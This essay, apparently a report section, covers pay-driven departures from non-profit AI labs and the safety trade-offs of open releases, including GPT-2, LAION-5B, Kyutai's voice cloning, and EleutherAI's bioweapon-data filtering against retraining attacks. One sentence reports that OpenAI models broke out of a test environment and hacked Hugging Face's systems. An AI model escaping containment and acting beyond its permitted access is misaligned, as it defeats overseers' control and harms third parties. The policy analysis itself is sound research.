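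The best pay data come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau employment records.

| | 2001 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers in industry | 48% | 68% (2019) |
| Pay at the top 1 percent mark in industry, in 2015 dollars | $595,000 | $1.94 million (2021) |
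| Pay at the top 1 percent mark in universities, in 2015 dollars | $301,000 | $392,000 (2021) |

Researchers who left universities for industry earned 63 percent more three years later than those who moved between universities, after adjusting for earlier differences. They also published about 65 percent fewer papers a year, while their patents rose more than sixfold. Stern's 24 percent discount, the pay researchers give up to be able to publish, is smaller than this pay gap. A researcher who valued publishing at that rate would accept about $760,000 at an open lab over $1 million at a secretive company, but would not accept a typical university salary instead.

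None of this measures non-profit labs directly. Akcigit and colleagues count everyone outside universities and business schools as industry, so a professor who joined Ai2 would appear to have left for industry, and an Ai2 researcher who joined Microsoft would not appear to have changed sector. Their data stop in 2021 and exclude the value of unexercised stock options. Miserocchi and colleagues rely on self-reported online job histories, and their top companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

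Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, found that 21.8 percent of non-managerial AI staff at the companies it tracks left within a year, compared with 16.8 percent of software engineers. At that rate, a lab with 200 AI staff would lose more than 40 people a year, so Ai2's losses to Microsoft were unusual because of who left, not how many.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

The highest reported offer to someone from a non-profit lab went to Matt Deitke, who had worked at Ai2 before he co-founded the Seattle start-up Vercept in 2024. Asianet Newsable, citing The New York Times, reported that Deitke turned down $125 million from Meta in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta offered about $250 million over four years. GeekWire reports that Deitke left Vercept to accept this offer, which averages about $62.5 million a year, equal to 43 percent of Ai2's total spending in 2024.

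Such offers are rare, and some of the figures are disputed. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's model team, more than $200 million over several years. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's side said he was exaggerating by presenting this as the usual offer, and Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said he had received no such bonus. A recruiter quoted in the same article thinks only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can both develop and deploy a foundation model, which helps explain the high offers.

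Ordinary pay packages are a bigger problem for non-profit labs, because they affect everyone on the staff. A well-funded charity could match the salaries that companies pay but not the shares. OpenAI's London subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025, including sales and policy staff, and they cost it about £2.3 million each, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. About two thirds of that was shares. The total is roughly $3 million a person, so Ai2's entire 2024 spending would have covered fewer than 50 such employees, with nothing left for computers. In Pave's data, newly hired senior research scientists received a median grant of more than $4 million in shares, while median base pay at that level was no more than about $321,000 in any of the main AI jobs.

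Non-profit labs used to have one clear advantage over start-ups: their researchers did not have to build a product. Neolabs, companies that well-known researchers have founded to do research before selling anything, now offer this freedom too, along with shares. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often only as a research demonstration.

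The total depends on the definition of a neolab. The investment firm Leonis Capital counted 119 that had together received $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The average is about $790 million per company on either count, more than twice the total pledged to Kyutai.

The largest of these companies have raised far more. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has raised $8 billion in total, according to Singh. Neolabs also attract people who might otherwise have stayed in universities. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student who took leave to found Flapping Airplanes. Investors gave the company $180 million in January 2026, although he had no near-term plan to make money. Until recently, someone with a long-term research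 idea and no product needed a university or a donor.

### Donors who also invest

Some donors to open labs have also invested in these companies. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta in November 2025, raised $1.03 billion (€884 million) before it had a product or research results of its own. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* cites reports that the investors included Eric Schmidt's personal fund, Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé's company CMA CGM. All three of Kyutai's donors therefore have links to AMI Labs, and LeCun is one of Kyutai's original advisers.

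AMI Labs raised nearly three times as much as Kyutai's donors had pledged. The money came from many investors, and LeMagIT does not report how much each put in, so we can't tell whether Niel or Schmidt gave more to Kyutai or to AMI Labs. A donor may support both out of a wish for public research and a belief that a particular company will do well. But AMI Labs has its head office in Paris and works on world models, which Kyutai has also taken up. The donors are therefore probably helping to pay for a company that competes with Kyutai for the same researchers. AMI Labs can also offer those researchers shares.

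### Pay, compute or freedom to publish?

The table tests three explanations against the best-documented moves. "Against" means that the researchers seem to have given something up in that respect.

| Move | Pay or shares | Compute | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers to Kyutai, 2023 | Against | Weak: ample for a new lab, but less than at big companies | Strong, by their chief executive's account |
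| Departures from OpenAI, by early 2018 | Strong: Greg Brockman blamed pay | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI's staff to its new company, 2019 | Strong | Strong | No evidence |
| Matt Deitke, from Ai2 to Vercept and then Meta, 2024–25 | Strong | Plausible | No evidence |
| Three Kyutai founders start Gradium, 2025 | Strong | No evidence | Against |
| Ai2's Olmo team to Microsoft, 2026 | Likely, but terms unknown | Strong | Against |
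| Nathan Lambert, from Ai2 to Trillium Labs, 2026 | Probably against | Probably against | Fits: still open research |

Pay, compute or both could explain three of these moves: the one to OpenAI's new company, Deitke's, and the one to Microsoft. Pay and compute are hard to separate because companies tend to offer them together. Storyboard18's *Meta's $250 million offer for 24-year-old AI researcher* (2025) reports that Meta promised some recruits tens of thousands of GPUs. Stern's method would suit this problem well, since a sought-after researcher may have several offers with different amounts of money and compute. Until someone collects data on such offers, we mostly have to rely on what leavers and their former bosses say, and both may prefer to cite compute because it sounds better than money.

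Compute seems to matter to researchers apart from pay. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* reports that Israeli researchers often choose an employer for its problems, colleagues and computing resources. Celia Ford, in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, suggests that access to the newest systems may tempt outside experts even more than money, because they can't study those systems properly from outside. Ford was writing mainly about economists and philosophers, but the point applies at least as well to people who build models, since even a very generous salary would not let an Ai2 researcher train a frontier model.

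The wish to publish does much more to explain why researchers join non-profit labs than why they leave. None of those in the table who moved from a non-profit to a company did so for more openness, and those who went to Microsoft and Gradium probably accepted less of it. This fits the surveys, in which some people value publishing highly but most would give it up for enough money.

Two cases suggest that researchers also care about control over their work. Lambert left Ai2 when his work there had stalled, but he chose another non-profit over a company. Companies lose people for similar reasons. Mint reported in November 2026 that John Langford, who led Microsoft's AI Frontiers research group, had left after the company moved the group into its Microsoft AI division. Langford wrote that the division's philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research". Microsoft has not publicly responded.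 The company's interest in very large models thus helped drive Langford away, though it seems to have attracted Ali Farhadi from Ai2.

Andrej Karpathy seems to have left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017 mainly because Elon Musk recruited him, which fits none of the three explanations well.

### Can a lab succeed as a training ground?

Departures may be less harmful than they look, because researchers take their methods with them. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes this in China, where researchers call a model's size, mix of training data, order of training and many small tricks its "recipe". Much of a recipe comes from failed experiments. When the people who know it change jobs, it spreads to other companies and improves the whole field. For instance, Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024 and helped it catch up quickly on models that handle images and video.

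This argument is stronger for closed companies than for open labs. When someone leaves Alibaba, a method that only one company had can reach a second. Ai2 had already published its recipes, so its former staff mainly gave Microsoft their unwritten know-how, and Microsoft has less reason to publish what they do next. The evidence on publishing is mostly consistent with this. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after moving to a top company, researchers published 57 percent fewer papers than those who took tenure-track posts, but produced more highly cited AI papers. Jurowetzki (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that movers' citations rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed in industry. Both studies rely mostly on years when companies published more freely, so the benefit to the public may well be smaller now.

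The argument that a lab can succeed by training people who then leave is more convincing. Universities have always worked this way, and even rich companies lose researchers. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. If ByteDance can't prevent such departures, a non-profit lab should probably not judge itself by whether it keeps everyone. It could hire promising people early in their careers, give them interesting work for a few years and expect many to leave.

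For this to work, enough experienced people have to stay to teach the newcomers, and the lab has to write down what it knows. Open labs have an advantage because the code, data and checkpoints they publish for outsiders are just as useful to their own new staff. Ai2's record in 2026 is encouraging but incomplete. The lab released Molmo 3 after losing that project's leader, but it has not yet replaced its largest Olmo model.

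## What open release has meant for safety and misuse

Anyone can download an open model, including people who want to misuse it. They can generally remove its safeguards by training it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw the model. Non-profit labs have handled this problem in different ways since 2019, and have sometimes withheld work despite their promises to publish.

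### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, when OpenAI was still entirely a charity, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the uses that worried the lab, including fake news articles, impersonation, online abuse and spam. OpenAI expected others to reproduce the model, but thought a delay would limit how many groups could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

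In May the lab adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for problems after each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process, which took nine months. The table also gives results from a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the models' text.

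| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not in the survey |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Before the full release of GPT-2, OpenAI studied it with four research partners, including Cornell and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The largest model scored barely higher than the next largest, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing and showed that the copies could produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

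OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise the model's output. Its best detector was right about 95 percent of the time, but at that accuracy most of the posts it flags can still be human-written if the model produces only a small share of the total. If 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website came from the model, and the detector erred equally often on both kinds of post, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 but also flag 4,950 that people wrote. That means 84 percent of the flagged posts would be false positives. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

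OpenAI also monitored online forums for misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or governments, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

It is also unclear whether the delay achieved much. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Oren Etzioni, then head of Ai2, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

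OpenAI formed its capped-profit company in March 2019 and published the full GPT-2 model that November, so a wish to sell the model does not explain the delay well. OpenAI kept GPT-3, which followed in 2020, on its own servers.

### Marginal risk

By November 2019, keeping GPT-2 secret would not have stopped a determined person from building something similar, as OpenAI itself pointed out. A release does less harm if people can already do the same damage in another way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. They propose six steps for assessing it. One of their examples is the use of a model to find flaws in software automatically:

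1. Identify the threat. Attackers could use the model to discover flaws that let them break into computers. They might be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already have automatic tools for this, some of them free. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. Many also pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and protect their systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough.
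4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way. Closed models would not necessarily be safer, since an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Language models help defenders as well, for instance by extending the reach of a popular program for testing open-source software.
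6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case but high for fake intimate images. Software such as Photoshop had long made these images possible, but people could train an open image model to depict a particular person, and others could then use it without special skill, in some cases on a phone. There were already victims.

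The conclusion about software flaws was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. In July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* described two closed models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, as having dangerous cyber abilities, so steps 4 and 6 would need new answers for an open model of similar strength. The method is still useful because it shows which facts would change the conclusion.

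A more serious problem is that if each lab compares its model only with what is already public, every release makes the next one easier to justify, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits, such as that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen harms. Several of them worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including EleutherAI, Meta and Hugging Face. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not contain enough evidence to show an increased risk, but they did not claim to have shown that open models are safe.

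### The illegal images in LAION-5B

The clearest harm connected with a non-profit lab's release came from a dataset rather than a model. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.8 billion images on the public web and their captions. Developers used it to train leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He and his colleagues mainly compared digital fingerprints, known as hashes, with child-protection groups' databases of known abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They did not look at the images themselves. They used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can recognise a known image even after small changes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection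 confirmed matches where possible. The audit found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

Before the audit, anti-abuse researchers had thought that image generators could produce such images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photos of children, Fortune (2023) reported. The audit suggested that some models had learned from images of real abuse.

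Thiel could do this work because LAION-5B was public. Outsiders can't run the same check on a company's private dataset, so we don't know how many private datasets have the same fault. But public release also made the problem harder to fix. LAION took the dataset down at once and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it, but couldn't make them do it. Image generators already trained on the original dataset also remained in use.

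The repair took eight months. LAION (2024) obtained more than 16 million hashes of known images and web addresses from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus about 3,100 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own dataset, which allowed it to find the illegal links without opening them. LAION had computed its hashes in 2023, after a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could tamper with the images behind the links. It removed 2,236 illegal links. It also removed about 65 million other links, roughly 1 percent of the total, whose images an automatic filter had rated almost certainly unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords.

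LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and thinks many of those links were already dead, but the limit holds only for images its partners already knew about. LAION also relied on exact hashes, which change completely if somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. Only 1,714 of Thiel's hashes (55 percent) matched, so exact matching probably missed some images. Removing 65 million suspicious links presumably eliminated many of the rest.

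The organisation helped people who still had the old dataset by letting them compare it with the new version and delete any links missing from the new one. Because the missing links were overwhelmingly harmless, the comparison would not give anyone a usable list of illegal ones.

LAION complained that it first heard of the audit from a journalist, a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, because security researchers usually warn the people responsible first so that they can act before the public finds out. But LAION had screened the dataset before publication with filters that it now says are not reliable enough alone. LAION and Stanford's researchers both recommend that anyone who collects images from the web get hash lists from child-protection groups.

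### Kyutai and voice cloning

Kyutai had to make a similar decision about copying people's voices. In July 2025 it released a text-to-speech model that can imitate a voice from a ten-second recording, but left out one component "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025). This component turns a recording into a set of numbers describing the voice, which the rest of the model needs in order to speak. Kyutai published the numbers for several hundred voices from existing datasets, so users could choose one of these but not add their own. It also invited people to donate their voices, and reported that by February 2026 it had received 374 submissions and accepted 228.

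This careful compromise gave developers a working model and let Kyutai limit cloning to people who had agreed to it. How much harm it prevented depends on what else was available. In Kyutai's own tests, its model scored 77.1 for similarity to the original speaker in English, while CSM, a Sesame model that anyone could already download, scored 82.5. A fraudster who wanted an English voice therefore had little need for Kyutai's component. In French, Kyutai's model scored 78.7 and the best competitor it was tested against scored 63.8, so withholding the component probably mattered more there.

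Kyutai changed its approach within six months. In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary laptop and lets users who run it themselves clone a voice from any recording, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* documentation forbids imitating anyone without their explicit and lawful consent. Downloaders must also accept these terms and share their contact details.

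Such terms may discourage careless users and give Kyutai some legal protection, but they will do little to stop fraudsters. Even well-meaning developers may overlook them. The documentation lists projects that use the model, including one that lets players talk to characters in the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* in their original voices, but does not mention whether the actors agreed.

Kyutai's documentation gives no reason for the change. Voice cloning has good uses, such as the lab's own prototype for people who have lost their speech, and a few hundred donated voices can't restore a patient's own voice. Kyutai may also have decided that holding the component back achieved little because other cloning tools had spread. If so, its reasoning was similar to OpenAI's in November 2019.

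### Ai2's releases and safety tests

Ai2 was also cautious in 2019, when it at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model built with the University of Washington. Grover could both write fake news and detect it. The researchers found that the largest version could recognise text from Grover models with 92 percent accuracy, and argued that releasing strong generators would help people defend against fakes.

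Solaiman and colleagues disagreed in part, because a release also helps forgers. They also got better results by training a detector from RoBERTa, a language model not designed to write text. If this holds generally, defenders need examples of a generator's output more than the generator itself. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2 while still withholding the larger models.

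Ai2 now releases the weights, data and code of its main language models together, under licences that allow almost any use. Its assistants do get safety training. For Tülu 3, the lab used six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, which measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and XSTest, which checks whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

These tests are useful to developers who want a public chatbot to refuse sensibly. They reveal much less about deliberate misuse, since a person who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away. Ai2 also publishes base models that have not yet had refusal training. An open model's capabilities without refusals matter more.

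### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons from the data.

The team filtered the text in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which the team had compiled with a language model from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90 percent of the text passed because it contained fewer than two of the terms. A small language model then sorted the remaining documents into worrying ones and ordinary biology. The full run took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $5,800, which even EleutherAI could afford. CoreWeave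 donated the processors that the team used to develop the filters.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. One used all the data. For the strictest version, the team dropped every document that the blocklist had flagged, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. For a milder version, the team used the second filtering stage during the last phase of training, which kept more harmless biology text.

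To measure what the models knew, the team used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

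The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these safeguards, quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless text, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of weapons biology.

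O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has clear limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Ten thousand steps of retraining is also not very many, because someone who can retrain a model can usually continue. Finding good data to retrain it on may be harder. Making the fairly harmless test and its dataset had cost other researchers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous equivalent would presumably be harder to assemble.

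The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts. Filtering does not seem to prevent bad behaviour in general. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

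Only a lab that trains its own model from scratch can filter the data this way. Ai2 started DR Tulu 2 from an Alibaba model, so it inherited the effects of whatever training data Alibaba had chosen to include.

### What researchers can do with open models

*Deep Ignorance* also shows how openness helps safety research. EleutherAI started from a public dataset and reused the design of its own Pythia models, then trained matching models with and without the dangerous text. Outsiders can't do this with a company's private data. Several companies that build frontier models have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. EleutherAI released its models and code so that others could study the internal workings of models that lack dangerous knowledge, but withheld its dataset of filtered text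 as a precaution.

Kapoor and colleagues give further examples. To learn whether a model exaggerates the biases in its training data, researchers need to compare the model with the data. A team that simulated how people behave online, including how they insult each other, needed a model without the safety filters that most companies impose. Companies also regularly retire old models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them.

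But not all such research requires a public release. The Middlebury researchers studied the risks of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the larger versions. Such an arrangement exposes far fewer people to a dangerous model. It also takes long negotiations and lets the developer decide who may look for faults, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, which had angered EleutherAI's Stella Biderman.

Open-weight models allow many more people to do safety research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on these models. The company, which releases such models itself, wants to know, among other questions, whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computers more than its skill at attacking them. An answer would be useful to developers of both open and closed models.

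Openness has clearly made some safety research possible, but there is much less evidence about how much harm that research has prevented. In the best example of outsiders finding a fault that the developer then fixed, LAION repaired its data after others had already trained on it.

### How far non-profit models trail

The risk that non-profit labs add depends largely on how their models compare with others that people can download. Ai2's Olmo 3 nearly matched Qwen 3, which was about seven months old when Olmo 3 was released, and Ai2 has not replaced its larger Olmo since. Marin's Snowball was an estimated nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months.

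Adding these ranges puts a model like Snowball roughly 15 to 27 months behind the best closed models. This estimate is rough, partly because the figures for the gap between open and closed models date from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since. But the best open-weight models are much larger than Snowball, so a comparison at equal size understates how far behind it is. The much larger model from Abu Dhabi's IFM may be closer, but an ambitious government backs that institute.

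General-purpose models from non-profit labs probably add very little risk, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to choose Olmo 3 when more capable open-weight models are free to download. The lower capability that makes these releases safer also makes the labs less competitive.

This argument is weaker where a small lab is ahead. Kyutai led its competitors at imitating French voices, and it withheld the voice component. Ai2's DR Tulu 2 matches models a hundred times its size at searching for information, though it seems much less dangerous than a voice cloner. Data and training methods also need separate consideration, because a company with far more compute can use them in a stronger model. LAION's dataset influenced several leading image generators without LAION having to build one.

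The argument also depends on companies continuing to release stronger models. If they stopped, the best non-profit models could become the most capable ones that anyone can download, and their marginal risk would rise even if the models did not change.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, which led to an argument in Washington over whether companies should keep releasing weights. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer thought this release was sensible, because Kimi K3 was not a frontier model and probably lacked dangerous cyber abilities. But he expected Chinese models to reach a dangerous level within about six months, and thought releasing the weights of such models would be a disaster for everyone's security, including China's. He predicted that China would reach the same conclusion, and pointed to a Reuters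 report that it was considering restrictions.

The policy writer Dean Ball made a similar argument about frontier models in general. In posts quoted in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, he wrote that without a major technical breakthrough in safety, the national security implications of releasing such models' weights would soon be "simply too severe". He said he did not like this conclusion. Critics attributed his view to OpenAI's influence, but Ball said it was his own.

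David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that relying on a single model would give attackers a single target and make the world more vulnerable. He also said free AI should be good for chips, which Nvidia sells. Sacks is right that closed companies would profit from a ban, but Nvidia has a financial interest in avoiding one, so neither side's motives can settle the question.

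Supporters of openness also argue that people can make a model safer if they can inspect it. Base Labs, a research group at the AI company Baseten, writes in *A note from the lab* that science needs correction from outside and that "a mind anyone can study is safer". In a summary on Lambert's reading list, Florian Brand argues that people regularly get past the guardrails of closed models and have already caused harm with them, while the risks of open-weight models remain hypothetical.

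Brand's comparison is useful, since a closed model with weak safeguards may be little safer than an open one. Keeping weights private also does not prevent every accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI could shut the models down afterwards, which it could not have done if thousands of people had already downloaded them. Brand's argument also becomes weaker as open models improve, since the harms have been hypothetical partly because the models were not very capable.

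Inspection works best when outsiders have time to find a fault before it does much damage. Researchers can study an open model for years, but an attacker can use it on the day it comes out. The case for withholding weights therefore seems stronger for models that can break into well-defended networks, at least until developers have better safeguards. Openness seems much easier to justify for models such as Olmo and Pythia, because researchers can learn a lot from them and they are of very little use to attackers.

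American officials were reportedly discussing a rule that would let US companies release models no more capable than the leading Chinese open ones. This would base policy on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that of models already available. The rule would protect non-profit labs, whose models are well below that level, but the limit would rise whenever a more capable Chinese model was released, however dangerous it was. A broad ban on open weights would badly hurt non-profit labs, particularly those that build on Chinese models.

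### The EU's exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. Like other developers of general-purpose models, they must still adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

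The remaining duties are lighter for some labs than for others. Ai2 already publishes its training data, so summarising it adds little work. Kyutai did not release the audio it used to train Moshi, and would have more to disclose for any of its models that count as general-purpose. A model with a restrictive licence like BLOOM's might not qualify for the exemption.

Developers also lose the exemption if they make money from the model, for example by charging for access to it. The Act's preamble mentions technical support as another way to make money from a model, which could matter to Kyutai, whose new commercial arm sells technical help. Optional consulting on a model that anyone can download for free would probably not count, but a lab that required users to buy support would be more likely to lose the exemption.

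A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or do something the Act prohibits. Providers of exempt systems must still follow the transparency rules, under which they must mark generated speech as artificial. Kyutai therefore can't avoid these rules by releasing its voice software under an open-source licence.

The most important limit is that developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk get no exemption from the documentation duties. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

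Researchers usually estimate the number of operations used to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens, this is 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Ai2 could train a considerably larger open model and keep the open-source exemption, though the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.
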